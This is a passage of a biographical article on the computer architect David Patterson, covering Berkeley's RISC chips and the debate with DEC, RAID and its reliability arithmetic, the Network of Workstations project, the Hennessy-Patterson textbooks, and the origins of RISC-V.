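# David Patterson: a computer architect's career from Berkeley RISC and RAID to Google's TPUs

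## From UCLA to the first RISC chips, 1967 to the late 1980s

David Patterson (born 1947) is an American computer architect who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, for about four decades and then joined Google. He is best known for the reduced instruction set computer, or RISC, a processor with few, simple instructions that each run fast. He shared the 2017 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with John Hennessy of Stanford University, who ran a parallel RISC project in the 1980s and later became his co-author.

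Patterson had no interest in computers until 1967, when he was studying mathematics at UCLA. The university cancelled a course he wanted, so he took a beginners' class in the programming language Fortran instead, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Patterson* (2007). UCLA had no computer science major, so he took computing classes where he could and worked in a factory to support himself until one of his teachers found him a paid research job. He received his BA in 1969, his master's degree in 1970 and his PhD in 1976, supporting himself in graduate school partly by working at Hughes Aircraft. His thesis, *Verification of Microprograms*, dealt with the small programs inside a processor, which matter later in his career. Berkeley offered him a post in the summer of 1976 and he arrived in January 1977, which is probably why some biographies say he started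 in 1976.

His first project there, X-TREE, was a plan to connect many processor chips in a tree structure. The group also planned to design the processor, the programming language and the operating system, but it had no funding and no computers of its own.

### The VAX and its microcode

A processor carries out basic commands from a fixed list called its instruction set, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch the number at this place in memory". A program called a compiler translates Fortran or C code into long sequences of these commands. Through the 1970s, designers kept lengthening the list. They hoped that instructions closer to the statements of a programming language would make compilers easier to write and programs shorter, which mattered because memory was expensive.

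Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) launched the VAX, a line of minicomputers, in 1977. In *A Historical Look at the VAX*, Mashey (2006) calls it "the quintessential CISC architecture", where CISC stands for complex instruction set computer. In *Reduced Instruction Set Computers*, Patterson (1985) counted 303 VAX instructions, ranging from 16 to 456 bits long. One of them, INDEX, calculated the address of an element in a table and checked that the element lay inside the table.

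Separate circuits for each of 303 such commands would have been unmanageable, so DEC used microcode, a small program inside the processor that carries out each complex instruction as a series of simpler steps. These steps are stored in a special memory called the control store. The VAX-11/780's control store held 5,120 words of 96 bits, or nearly half a million bits, compared with about 14,000 on DEC's earlier PDP-11/40. Microcode had made sense when main memory was about ten times slower than the control store, because fetching one instruction that set off many quick internal steps saved a lot of waiting. By the late 1970s, faster memory chips and caches (small, quick memories that hold recently used data) had closed most of that gap.

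What a designer gains or loses by a change to the instruction set follows from the execution time equation:

running time = number of instructions × clock cycles per instruction × length of a clock cycle

Complex instructions reduce the number of instructions a program needs, but each one tends to take more clock cycles because it involves more steps. They can also make each cycle longer, because complicated control circuits are slower. On the VAX-11/780, a clock cycle lasted 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and DEC engineers later found that an average instruction took about ten cycles. The machine therefore took about two microseconds per instruction, or ran about half a million instructions a second.

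### Autumn 1979: a rejected paper

DEC was having trouble with its microcode. Sam Fuller, who had moved there from Carnegie Mellon University and knew Patterson's thesis work, invited him to spend September to December 1979 at a VAX site in Massachusetts. Patterson saw engineers constantly finding errors. The VAX designers had expected some and set aside 1,024 words of rewritable control store for corrections. By the following year, DEC had issued more than 50 patches.

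Patterson was already convinced that microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, were the future of computing. He recalls that most people at DEC thought they were toys. If he was right, VAX-style instruction sets would move onto chips along with their bugs, which nobody could correct after the chips were sold. So he wrote a paper proposing microprocessors with extra memory for patching their microcode, and sent it to the magazine *IEEE Computer*.

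The magazine rejected it. By his account, the reviewers said this was a stupid way to design a microprocessor, and he agreed. But he still believed that nobody could write a VAX's microcode without a great many bugs. He could hold both beliefs by giving up complex instructions. If each instruction is simple enough for the circuits to carry out directly, the chip needs no microcode and therefore no microcode patches.

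### RISC I and RISC II

DEC had also made him think about what a university could realistically build. He noticed that courses have hard deadlines and that students care about grades. In January 1980 he started a graduate class that investigated simple instruction sets by simulation. In the spring the students learned chip design using Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's method, which had simplified the rules enough for computer scientists to lay out chips themselves. In the autumn a class began work on the processor. Patterson ran the project with his Berkeley colleague Carlo Séquin. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for it, and MOSIS, a shared manufacturing service, had the chips made.

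The group set itself a few rules, which Patterson and Sequin, in *A VLSI RISC*, admit were somewhat artificial. Every instruction should be the same length and finish in one cycle. Only "load" and "store" could access main memory, and all other instructions had to work on registers, the handful of storage slots inside the processor. Loads and stores ended up taking two cycles, the only exception to the one-cycle rule.

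Before settling the design, students measured what ordinary C and Pascal programs spend their time on and found that procedure calls took the most. A procedure is a self-contained piece of a program that other pieces call to do a job. Calls made up only 12 to 15 percent of the statements executed but about 45 percent of the memory traffic. To free the registers for the new procedure, the processor has to copy the caller's values to memory before the procedure starts and copy them back when it ends.

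Register windows were Berkeley's remedy. The chip carries far more registers than a program can see at once. In the design of 1981 a procedure sees 32:

- ten global registers, which all procedures share;
- six "high" registers, which hold the values its caller handed over;
- ten local registers for its own work;
- six "low" registers, for values it will hand to any procedure it calls.

When one procedure calls another, the hardware slides the window along so that the caller's six low registers become the new procedure's six high registers. The values are already in place, so nothing has to be copied. On return, the window slides back. Because of this overlap, each window adds 16 new registers, and eight windows plus the ten global registers make 138. If calls nest so deeply that the windows run out, software saves some of them to memory, but with eight windows that happened in fewer than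 one call in a hundred. The group estimated that a typical call and return needed 19 accesses to data in memory on the VAX and an average of 0.2 on RISC I.

A second technique, the delayed jump, kept the chip from wasting cycles. RISC I fetched the next instruction while executing the current one, so it would fetch the wrong instruction whenever the current one was a jump. The designers redefined the jump to take effect one instruction late and left the compiler to find a useful instruction to fill the gap.

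The chip had 31 instructions (Patterson's 1985 survey lists 39) and 78 registers in six windows, fewer than planned. Control circuits took up 6 percent of its area, compared with about half on the Motorola 68000, a leading commercial microprocessor of the time. The design took 15 person-months, while the 68000's took 100.

The first chips came back in October 1981 and only partly worked, because the factory had processed one layer wrongly. Good ones arrived in May 1982, but they were slow. Simulations had predicted 400 nanoseconds per instruction, a figure Patterson and Sequin had called optimistic for student designers in *RISC I*, and the chip generally needed about 2,000. "RISC 1 worked basically, but very slowly," Patterson said in 2007. The Computer History Museum's *Berkeley RISC I die photograph* gives its clock rate as 1 MHz, and sceptics were quick to criticise the chip's clock speed.

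RISC II made the case for RISC credible again. Two graduate students, Manolis Katevenis and Robert Sherburne, designed it as dissertation work, without class deadlines. It had a much denser register file and worked the first time.

| | RISC I as simulated, 1981 | RISC I as built | RISC II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | – | 44,420 | about 41,000 |
| Registers | 138 | 78 | 138 |
| Time per instruction | 400 ns | about 2,000 ns | 500 ns, then 330 ns |

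The second RISC II figure comes from a version with finer circuitry, which was also a quarter smaller than the 68000. The speed promised in 1981 was therefore attainable, though the first chip missed it by a factor of five. ETHW's *First RISC (Reduced Instruction-Set Computing) Microprocessor 1980-1982*, the page for a commemorative plaque at Berkeley, credits a corrected RISC I with beating the VAX on almost every real-world test. That is hard to reconcile with Patterson's own account. In simulations, RISC I was about twice as fast as a VAX, so a chip running five times slower than simulated would have lost. RISC II was the chip that competed with the VAX, running at 85 to 256 percent of its speed depending on the program.

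### "The Case for the Reduced Instruction Set Computer"

In the summer of 1980, before he had a working chip, Patterson drafted a manifesto for RISC. David Ditzel, a former Berkeley student by then at Bell Laboratories, sent back such good comments that he became co-author. Patterson has said he timed the paper so that people would already be arguing about the idea when the results came in.

In *The Case for the Reduced Instruction Set Computer*, Patterson and Ditzel began by explaining why instruction sets had grown. One reason was slow memory, which no longer applied. Another was marketing, since a long list of powerful instructions looks good in a brochure. But compilers used few of these instructions. In code from one IBM compiler, 10 instructions accounted for 80 percent of all instructions executed, and 30 accounted for 99 percent. The complex instructions were also not always fast.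 On the VAX-11/780, a sequence of simple instructions did the same work as the INDEX instruction 45 percent faster.

The rest of the case for RISC concerned chip design. A VAX took at least three years to design, and chip density was doubling about every two, so a complex design risked being outdated by the time it was released. If adding an instruction lengthens the clock cycle by 10 percent, every other instruction slows down too, so the instruction is worth adding only if it makes up for this with a gain of more than 10 percent overall. A simple design also frees chip area for something more useful, such as a cache.

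This evidence was suggestive at best. INDEX is one instruction on one model, and a careless implementation could explain its slowness as easily as a bad idea could. Patterson and Ditzel had no RISC chip to measure and wrote only that a simple, very fast machine "should be possible". Their one striking performance figure came second-hand from IBM.

Patterson had sent the draft to friends at DEC, and Douglas Clark wrote back that he would publish a rebuttal. Clark wrote it with William Strecker, the architect of the VAX. Their five-page reply, "Comments on 'The Case for the Reduced Instruction Set Computer'", appeared directly after the original in the October 1980 issue of *Computer Architecture News*, an unrefereed newsletter. Patterson, an unknown assistant professor, was now publicly arguing with the designers of the most admired minicomputer of the day. He recalls three conference debates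 that packed the room and went on for hours, with people shouting at each other.

The VAX's defenders could reply that if it spent too many cycles on each instruction, DEC could build a better one. Hennessy concedes in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Hennessy* (2007) that the RISC side had trouble in those years because it could not explain why simple machines were faster. He adds that DEC never quite managed to build the better VAX.

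A more fundamental objection was that RISC I might owe all of its simulated speed to the register windows and none to the short instruction list. Patterson and Sequin granted that the windows contributed a good deal, but replied that the windows fit on the chip only because control had shrunk from half the area to 6 percent. That is a fair point about space, but it leaves open how fast a simple instruction set would be without windows.

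Better evidence came from complex machines. DEC found that a fifth of the VAX's instructions took up 60 percent of its microcode but made up only 0.2 percent of the instructions executed. By leaving those instructions to software, DEC fitted a VAX processor onto a single chip. A nine-chip version with the full instruction set used five to ten times the resources but ran only 20 percent faster. IBM researchers restricted a compiler for the System/370 mainframe to simple register instructions, and programs ran 50 percent faster than with the best previous compiler, which could use the full instruction set. Patterson reported both results in 1985, and neither involved register windows.

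### What DEC's engineers measured

The execution time equation contains the explanation that Hennessy missed, and a small example from the 1981 paper already shows it. To sort 2,800 strings of text, the VAX executed about 1.05 million instructions and took 1.6 seconds. The simulated RISC I executed 1.63 million instructions, over 50% more, and its clock cycle was twice as long, at 400 nanoseconds instead of 200. It still finished in 0.8 seconds because it averaged about 1.2 cycles per instruction, while the VAX averaged roughly eight.

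That was one small program on a chip that did not yet exist. The thorough comparison came a decade later, and from DEC. In "Performance from Architecture" (1991), Dileep Bhandarkar and the same Douglas Clark who had written the rebuttal set a VAX 8700 against the M/2000, a machine from MIPS, the company that grew out of Hennessy's project. They picked the pair because the hardware was organised in similar ways, so that most of the remaining difference would come from the instruction sets. On nine standard test programs the averages were:

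| | Instructions (VAX = 1) | Cycles per instruction | Cycles for the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX 8700 | 1.00 | 9.88 | 9.88 |
| MIPS M/2000 | 2.17 | 1.71 | 3.71 |

The MIPS machine had to execute more than twice as many instructions, but each took less than a fifth as many cycles. Overall, the other machine needed about 2.7 times as many cycles, and the ratio ranged from just under 2 to almost 4 on individual programs.

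That figure excludes the third factor, the length of the cycle, which could favour either side. The VAX 4000/300 of 1990 had a cycle of 28 nanoseconds, against 40 for the M/2000. Had it needed as many cycles per program as the 8700, the MIPS machine would still have been about 1.9 times as fast. Some of the advantage must also come from the compilers, since a better compiler cuts the instruction count on any machine. But the M/2000 had no register windows, so the result is strong evidence against the objection that windows explained the whole advantage. Patterson has called the study the best quantitative account of what the dispute was about, and gave the other side credit for publishing it.

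### Who else had the idea

Berkeley supplied the name RISC and much of the publicity, but simple instruction sets came earlier. *The CLIPPER Processor Instruction Set Architecture and Implementation*, a description of a later commercial chip, traces them to the machines that Seymour Cray designed at Control Data in the 1960s, then to IBM's 801, and then to Berkeley and Stanford. Patterson's own histories give much the same order.

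The 801 has the strongest claim to being first. John Cocke and George Radin's group at IBM Research began it in 1975 and had a working machine in 1979, with 120 instructions and no microcode. Cocke was interested in compilers and in matching the instruction set to what a very good compiler could use. IBM kept the results to itself until 1982, but Patterson lists "rumors of the 801" among the inspirations for his project. Cocke also visited Berkeley and encouraged the students. The plaque's page dates the visit to 1981, though Patterson was no longer sure of the date by 2007. The two groups were in touch within weeks of the first class, since the 1980 manifesto cites a private communication from Cocke in February of that year.

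Hennessy started Stanford's MIPS project in 1981, also with a brainstorming class. His background was in compilers, and unlike Patterson, he reasoned that a microcoded machine breaks a complex instruction into steps every time it runs one, while a compiler can do that work once, before the program runs. His group also left out the circuits that make one instruction wait for another's result, and had the compiler order the instructions to avoid conflicts.

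The main technical disagreement between the RISC camps was over how to keep values in registers. IBM and Stanford relied on clever compilers to decide which values should stay there. Berkeley had no compiler specialists on the project, so it solved the problem in hardware. Only about 15 percent of the instructions its chips executed were loads and stores, compared with 30 percent on IBM's 801 and 35 percent on Stanford's MIPS. But the extra hardware took up chip area, slowed the clock, and meant saving two to three times as many registers whenever the computer switched programs. Patterson conceded in 1985 that compilers would clearly be the better solution if they could match that 15 percent.

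### SPARC, and why Intel kept the desktop

After RISC II, few engineers disputed that RISC chips were fast. Skeptics argued instead that switching to them was impractical. Patterson calls this the railroad argument. A different track gauge might be better, but nobody will re-lay a whole network that already uses the old one. In computing, the obstacle was existing software, because programs compiled for one instruction set do not run on another.

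Sun Microsystems, a young company, could ignore this. Its workstations, powerful desktop machines for engineers, ran the Unix operating system. Unix and its programs were written mostly in C, so moving them to a new processor largely meant recompiling them. Bill Joy, a Sun founder and former Berkeley student, read Katevenis's dissertation and asked Patterson to help design a RISC chip. Patterson joined as a consultant and advised the team to start from the Berkeley design and, where a detail was in doubt, follow the 68000, which Sun's existing machines used. When the compiler group did not want to adopt Stanford's method of allocating registers, he told them they had better have register windows. At one point he urged Sun to drop its own design and adopt MIPS, so that RISC's supporters would share one instruction set. Joy refused because of MIPS's pricing.

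Sun introduced the result, SPARC, in 1987. Berkeley had sought no patents on RISC I, which made it easier for others to follow. By the end of the decade, most large chip makers had a RISC design.

The railroad argument did hold for personal computers, whose users bought finished programs already translated into the instruction set of Intel's x86 processors and could not recompile them. From the mid-1990s, Intel's processors translated x86 instructions into simpler ones inside the chip and executed those with the techniques that RISC designers had favoured. The translation used extra transistors and power. Arm's *RISC versus CISC Wars in the PrePC and PC Eras Part 1* calls this the "CISC tax" and judges it a small drawback compared with the benefit of access to the PC market. As chips grew to millions of transistors, translation took up a shrinking share of each chip, and the scarcity of chip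 area, on which Patterson and Ditzel had rested much of their case in 1980, mattered less every year.

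## RAID, networks of workstations and the textbooks, 1987 to 2016

By the mid-1980s RISC processors were getting faster so quickly that Patterson began to worry about the parts of a computer that were improving more slowly, especially its disks. His Berkeley colleague Randy Katz provided the starting point. Patterson recalled in his Computer History Museum interview that Katz had bought a spare disk for his Apple computer, been surprised at how small it was, and wondered what else people could do with such disks.

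A disk drive is a mechanical device, in which an arm moves to the right track and waits for the data to come round. Between 1971 and 1981 IBM only halved the time its best disks needed to move the arm, and did not make them spin faster. In *A Case for Redundant Arrays of Inexpensive Disks (RAID)* (1988), Patterson, Garth Gibson (the project's lead graduate student) and Katz calculated how much slow disks would limit the gain from faster processors. If a program spends 10 percent of its time on its disks, a processor ten times as fast cuts the other 90 percent to 9 percent of the original running time. The total falls to 19 percent, so the program runs only about five times as fast. Even with a processor a hundred times as fast, it runs less than ten times as fast.

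They proposed to replace the large disk of a mainframe with many of the small disks that manufacturers were turning out for personal computers. The two types compared as follows:

| | IBM 3380 (mainframe) | Conner CP3100 (PC) |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 14 inches | 3.5 inches |
| Capacity | 7,500 MB | 100 MB |
| Price per MB | $10–18 | $7–10 |
| Maximum accesses per second | 200 | 30 |
| Power | 6,600 W | 10 W |
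| Rated mean time to failure | 30,000 hours | 30,000 hours |

Seventy-five of the small disks would hold as much as the IBM unit and could handle about 12 times as many accesses per second while using roughly a ninth of the power. Some of the figures for the CP3100, a new product, were guesses.

The group sent an early draft to former Berkeley students at IBM, who more or less rejected it. They pointed out that if you replace one disk with 40, something will break 40 times as often, which Patterson admits the group had not thought of.

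### The reliability arithmetic

The objection was correct. Mean time to failure is the average time a device runs before it fails. If disks fail independently and at a constant rate, the first failure among 100 disks with a mean time to failure of 30,000 hours will come after an average of 30,000 / 100 = 300 hours, or less than two weeks. Patterson and his co-authors called this "dismal". With 1,000 disks, the average time to the first failure is 30 hours.

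To remedy this, they added check disks, which hold enough extra information to reconstruct the contents of a failed disk. The array then loses data only if a second disk in the same group fails before the system has rebuilt the first one on a replacement.

Their main example has 100 data disks in ten groups of ten, with one check disk per group and a repair time of one hour. Each group has 11 disks, so one of them fails about every 30,000 / 11, or 2,727, hours. During the hour of repair, each of the ten surviving disks has a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing, so the chance of a second failure is about 1 in 3,000. The group therefore loses data about once in 2,727 × 3,000, or 8.2 million, hours. Ten groups lose data ten times as often, about once in 820,000 hours, or more than 90 years.

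In general, for D data disks in groups of G, with C check disks per group:

mean time to failure of the array = (mean time to failure of one disk)² / [(D + C × D/G) × (G + C − 1) × repair time]

With the numbers above, this is 30,000² / (110 × 10 × 1), or about 818,000 hours. In the denominator, 110 is the total number of disks and 10 is the number still working in a group after one fails.

The result depends heavily on the repair time. If a repair took a day instead of an hour, the same formula would give about 34,000 hours, hardly better than a single disk. Patterson and colleagues therefore suggested keeping spare disks permanently connected, so that rebuilding could start without waiting for a technician. The formula also covers only the disks, not the software, cables and electronics, and it assumes that disks fail independently, although a power surge can destroy several at once. Patterson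 and colleagues acknowledged all this and listed the real lifetime of an array as an open question. They also noted that IBM's disk lasted about 100,000 hours in practice, more than three times its rating, so the array's calculated advantage over it falls from a factor of 27 to about eight.

### Parity and the five RAID levels

The cheapest check information is parity. The parity bit is 1 if an odd number of the data bits in the same position are 1, and otherwise it is 0. With two data disks and a parity disk, four positions might look like this:

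| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Disk A | 1 0 1 1 |
| Disk B | 0 1 1 0 |
| Parity disk | 1 1 0 1 |

If disk B fails, the system applies the same rule to the two remaining rows. They differ in the second and third positions, which gives 0 1 1 0, the lost contents of B. This method works for ten data disks as well as two, provided only one disk is missing and the system knows which one.

The paper sorts disk arrays into five numbered types, called RAID levels. The last column below gives each level's maximum rate of small updates, such as changing a bank balance, per disk and relative to level 1.

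| Level | Protection | Check disks per ten data disks | Small updates per disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full copy of every disk | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | An error-correcting code, as in memory chips | 4 | 9% |
| 3 | Parity, with data spread bit by bit | 1 | 11% |
| 4 | Parity, with each block of data on one disk | 1 | 14% |
| 5 | As level 4, with parity spread over all disks | 1 | 75% |

Level 1, or mirroring, is simple but doubles the number of disks. Level 2 needs four check disks because its error-correcting code must identify the disk with the error. Level 3 needs only one because disk controllers can usually detect when a disk has failed. Both level 2 and level 3 spread every block of data across the whole group, so each request uses all the disks. That suits a supercomputer reading one enormous file but works poorly for a bank processing thousands of small transactions.

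Level 4 keeps each block whole on one disk, so ten disks can serve ten different readers at once. Writing is harder, because every change to the data also changes the parity. The system can update the parity without reading all the other disks, by comparing the old data with the new and flipping the parity bits wherever they differ. If disk A in the example changes from 1011 to 1001, only the third bit differs, and the parity changes from 1101 to 1111. The update takes four accesses: reading the old data and old parity, then writing the new data and new parity. Two of the four are always on the parity disk, so all the writes in a group queue up there.

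Level 5 removes the queue by rotating the parity among the disks. The parity for the first row of blocks might be on disk 5, for the second row on disk 4, and so on. Two writes to different rows can then often happen at the same time. The number of disks and the reliability stay the same, but the array handles small updates more than five times as fast as level 4. Patterson and colleagues favoured level 5 for most purposes, but still preferred mirroring for pure transaction processing if the customer could afford to leave half the capacity unused.

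### Who had it first, and who bought it

Most of these schemes already existed. Tandem Computers sold mirrored disks, and Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel supercomputers, had announced a level 2 system. Researchers elsewhere had proposed levels 3 and 4. When Patterson tried to explain the Berkeley idea, people kept telling him they already knew it and naming one of the earlier schemes. He numbered the schemes to show where his group's differed.

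Only level 5 seemed new to the Berkeley group, and by Patterson's account IBM probably had it first. Engineers working on one of IBM's small office computers had come up with rotated parity, but their part of the company published almost nothing, and the Berkeley group heard of the work only later. Patterson put IBM's lead at a few months or more, but it was probably longer. The Computer History Museum's *1988* page on RAID lists an IBM patent by Brian Clark and others, "Parity Spreading to Enhance Storage Access", filed in June 1986, a year and a half before Berkeley's first technical report. It also lists a 1977 filing by IBM's Norman Ken Ouchi on recovering data from a failed storage unit.

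The question came up again on the paper's thirtieth anniversary, when Tom Gardner, who had worked for several disk makers, complained to StorageNewsletter (2017) that the three had invented nothing. Engineers, he said, knew and used all five techniques before 1988. Katz replied that the three had never claimed to have invented disk arrays. *We Didn't Invent Disk Arrays But RAID* (Maleval, 2017) printed his reply in full. Gardner is right about the techniques, but Berkeley added a common way to compare them and the case for building arrays out of PC disks.

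In the winter of 1987–88 Patterson and Gibson took photocopies of the report to a course for disk engineers in Santa Clara. People copied and faxed it so widely that one engineer at the disk maker Seagate received it five times. Nobody shouted at them over RAID, as people had over RISC. The PC maker Compaq was among the first to sell an array, a level 4 system, and Data General was another early adopter. EMC had sold extra memory for IBM mainframes until IBM changed the connection and shut it out, so it needed a new product and began selling arrays of small disks. In his 2014 essay *How to Build a Bad Research Center*, Patterson describes such firms as hungry for market share, and says the market leaders followed only once others were making money.

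Patterson and Katz had thought of RAID mainly as a way to make storage faster, but PCs were too slow to need that. To the designers' surprise, customers wanted RAID so they could survive a disk failure. Berkeley did not patent RAID and received no royalties. Its second prototype, RAID-II, had 144 disks by Katz's count (Patterson remembered 200) and was fully working in 1992. It supplied data over a fast network, and Patterson believes it was the first network-attached storage device. Students spent more than 10,000 hours on the demonstration system in the Computer History Museum's *Disk Storage systems* exhibit. The industry later changed "inexpensive" in the name to "independent". Today most storage in servers and on networks uses some form of RAID.

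### A supercomputer made of workstations

Patterson spent a sabbatical in 1990 at Thinking Machines, which built supercomputers from large numbers of ordinary microprocessors. He was struck by how much work it took a small firm to combine them with its own network and software. Meanwhile, Sun and its rivals were selling complete workstations with the same kind of processor and constantly improving them. He began to ask how much worse it would be to simply connect a lot of workstations.

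Back at Berkeley, he started the Network of Workstations project, or NOW, with David Culler, who had worked on Thinking Machines' computers, and Tom Anderson, an operating systems researcher. They planned to connect ordinary desktop machines with a fast network so that the machines could work as one large computer. In *A Case for NOW (Networks of Workstations)*, Anderson, Culler and Patterson (1994) based their argument on production volume. An industry rule of thumb is that doubling production cuts unit cost by 10 percent. Manufacturers were shipping about 30,000 PCs for every supercomputer, which is nearly 15 doublings, so PCs should have about a fivefold cost advantage. The gap was wider for memory, which cost $40 a megabyte in a PC and $600 a megabyte in a Cray supercomputer.

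Supercomputers built from microprocessors also had this problem. They reached the market one to two years after workstations with comparable chips. Processors were improving by 50 percent a year, so a two-year delay left these supercomputers with less than half the speed they could have had. Their makers also had to adapt the operating system, and workstation companies spent as much on that software as on processor design.

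The workstations were also idle much of the time. For two months the group recorded activity on 53 machines used by Berkeley graduate students and found that even in the daytime more than 60 percent were completely free. They then simulated 64 such workstations doing their normal work plus a month of jobs from a 32-processor supercomputer at Los Alamos. The supercomputer jobs ran only 10 percent slower than on the original machine.

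People also had to be persuaded to share their machines. At one DEC laboratory that already borrowed idle machines, staff tapped their keyboards every so often to keep other people's programs from pushing their own data out of memory. The NOW group proposed saving the contents of a machine's memory before borrowing it and restoring them when the owner came back, which they expected to take less than four seconds.

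The network was the hard part, as a simulation of air pollution over Los Angeles illustrates. Anderson and colleagues used a mathematical model to predict how long it would take on different machines:

| Machine | Predicted time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cray C-90, 16 processors | 27 seconds | $30 million |
| Intel Paragon, 256 processors | 46 seconds | $10 million |
| 256 workstations on a shared Ethernet | 27,374 seconds | $4 million |
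| The same with a faster, switched network | 2,211 seconds | $5 million |
| Also with files spread over all the disks | 205 seconds | $5 million |
| Also with low-overhead messages | 21 seconds | $5 million |

On the usual office network, the workstations were about a thousand times slower than the Cray, and each improvement made them roughly ten times faster. The last improvement mattered because sending even a short message takes processor time. On the group's file servers, 95 percent of messages were under 200 bytes, so a network with more than eight times the bandwidth would have made that traffic only 20 percent faster. The table's figures are forecasts from a model that had come within 30 percent of measured times on three real machines, but the only workstation cluster among them had nine nodes.

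The project also returned to RAID. By 1994 Patterson and his co-authors conceded that RAID storage often cost twice as much per byte as single disks, because of the hardware needed to run it, and that the data became unreachable if the computer controlling it crashed. In a NOW, software could spread the data and parity over the disks of many workstations, any of which could take over from a failed one.

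### DASH and the sorting records

At Stanford, Hennessy was pursuing the opposite approach. *The Stanford Dash Multiprocessor*, by Lenoski, Laudon and colleagues, describes a machine in which all processors share one memory, so a program can use any piece of data as if it were local. Each processor has its own cache, and when one of them changes a value, special hardware prevents the others from using an outdated copy. A NOW has no such hardware, so a program running across several workstations has to send data between them in messages. This design is cheaper to build but usually harder to program. DASH needed only modest extra circuitry, and *The DASH Prototype* (Lenoski, Joe and colleagues, 1993) reports an overhead of 10 to 15 percent on a 48-processor machine. That figure does not include the delay of designing a special machine, which was Patterson's main complaint about supercomputers.

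NOW's most visible success was in sorting, where large shared-memory machines had traditionally held the records. Arpaci-Dusseau, Arpaci-Dusseau and colleagues, including Patterson, reported in *High-Performance Sorting on Networks of Workstations* (1997) that 64 workstations sorted 6 gigabytes in just under a minute. On an older test, 32 workstations sorted a million records in 2.41 seconds. The official Sort Benchmark list gives the previous record for that test as 4.2 seconds, on a Silicon Graphics multiprocessor. It also lists a 1998 Berkeley result of 8.41 gigabytes sorted in a minute on 95 workstations, compared with an earlier record of 3.5 gigabytes.

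The 1998 record was in a category for programs that only need to handle one fixed record format. In the general-purpose category, a 32-processor Silicon Graphics machine won that year with 5.8 gigabytes. Sorting also favours a cluster, because much of the work is moving data on and off disks and every workstation has its own. The 95 machines were connected by Myrinet, a network derived from those in parallel supercomputers. The records therefore showed that mass-produced computers with a very good network could beat expensive ones at a demanding job, but not whether people in an office building would lend out their desktops.

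Clusters spread anyway, mostly in machine rooms. They now make up over 80 percent of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to a 2026 review of Patterson's article *The Innovation Engine*, and nearly all data centres use them.

### The textbooks

Patterson and Hennessy wrote a book together while competing over hardware. Both disliked the architecture textbooks of the late 1980s, which Patterson compares to shopping catalogues because they described one computer after another. Students learned many ways to build a computer but not how to choose among them. Patterson was due to become chair of his department in July 1990 and assumed that this would end his technical career, so he told Hennessy they had to write the book now or never.

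Patterson and John Hennessy met three times a week at a DEC research laboratory in Palo Alto to write the book, and both thought they had not worked so hard since their dissertations. The title, *Computer Architecture: A Quantitative Approach*, was a dig at the RISC debates, which Patterson regarded as emotional and philosophical. The book explains early on how to measure performance, so that readers can use the execution time equation and measurements of real programs to judge how each later design affects running time. An experienced designer at Hewlett-Packard told Patterson that it contained 90 percent of what he knew.

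They also tested the book the way engineers test a product. After the first draft, their publisher, Morgan Kaufmann, printed a trial edition for university classes, and the two revised it using teachers' reports. Where they did not feel strongly about a topic, they followed the teachers' wishes. Producing two books instead of one was expensive for a small publisher that had never done an architecture book. Patterson had met publishers who missed deadlines, so the contract made Morgan Kaufmann pay a charity if it was late. The trial also had a commercial benefit, because some professors had already built courses around the book when the finished version came out in 1990.

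The publisher later persuaded them to write an undergraduate companion, *Computer Organization and Design: The Hardware/Software Interface*, which reached its fifth edition in 2013. Some years before that, Hennessy, by then president of Stanford, had told Patterson that he would not mind giving up work on the undergraduate book, but he kept working on the graduate one. Elsevier published the seventh edition of the graduate book, *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025), on 17 November 2025. The computer architect Christos Kozyrakis is the first new name on the cover. The book still begins with quantitative design and now has chapters on warehouse-sized computer systems and on chips designed for one type of task.

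### Five-year projects and service

Patterson ran his research in five-year projects, about as long as a Berkeley student takes to finish a PhD. In the 2014 essay he counts a dozen. He thinks a project can't be judged until a decade after it ends. Of the eight that were old enough, he considered three "home runs": RISC, RAID and NOW. He concluded that more and shorter projects give a researcher more chances. This is advice more than a finding, because it rests on his own assessment of his own career.

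Two later projects dealt with data centres and multicore chips. The RAD Lab, under way by 2007, tried to use machine learning to let one person run an internet service for millions of users. One of its students conceived Spark, a widely used system for processing data on clusters, after overhearing colleagues complain about an older system. The Par Lab worked on making software run well on chips with many processors. Berkeley Lab reported in 2008 that the Par Lab was expected to receive $10 million from Intel and Microsoft. Besides his term as department chair, Patterson chaired the Computing Research Association, which represents computer science research in North America, for four years. LittleSis lists him as president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in the field, from 2004 to 2006.

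## RISC-V, the Turing Award and Google's TPU, 2010 to 2026

The Par Lab, the multicore project that Patterson directed, also produced a new instruction set. Its researchers wanted to build and share experimental processors, and no existing instruction set suited them. Intel's x86 was complicated, and Intel guarded it with patents. The instruction set from Arm, the British company whose designs run most phones, had the same problems and at the time lacked 64-bit addresses.

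By May 2010 Andrew Waterman, a graduate student, had spent months trying out alternatives. He proposed reviving Alpha, DEC's nearly dead successor to the VAX, because he thought moving compilers, operating systems and other software to a new architecture would cost billions of dollars. Professor Krste Asanović considered Alpha too flawed to build on. Waterman gave in on 18 May, according to RISC-V International's *High RISC, High Reward* (2025), and the two of them and another student, Yunsup Lee, began work on RISC-V (pronounced "risk five"). They had planned to spend three months on it, but the first manual came out a year later, and they declared the design finished in 2014.

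Patterson's contribution is less clear. RISC-V International, which now maintains the standard, credits the other three with starting the work and mentions Patterson as the lab's director. But he is a co-author of the first manual, and lecture slides at ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, list all four as principal designers. The "V" in the name marks RISC-V as Berkeley's fifth RISC architecture, in a line that began with his RISC I.

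### The case for a free instruction set

Patterson helped make the public case for RISC-V in August 2014, much as he had for RISC in 1980. In *Instruction Sets Should Be Free*, Asanović and Patterson (2014) asked why companies should own the interface between hardware and software when anyone could use the internet's protocols or the Linux operating system. Negotiating a licence took 6 to 24 months and could cost $1 million to $10 million. An ordinary Arm licence only let the buyer use Arm's processor designs, while about 15 big companies had permission to create their own. An owner could also go out of business, as DEC had, and take its instruction sets with it.

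They argued that a free instruction set should be a RISC. Intel's chips translate their instructions into simpler, RISC-like ones internally so that they can keep running old programs. A new instruction set has no old programs to run, so the translation would bring no benefit. A new instruction set could also avoid the mistakes of earlier ones. They counted SPARC's register windows and the delayed jump among those mistakes, and Patterson's group had used both in RISC I.

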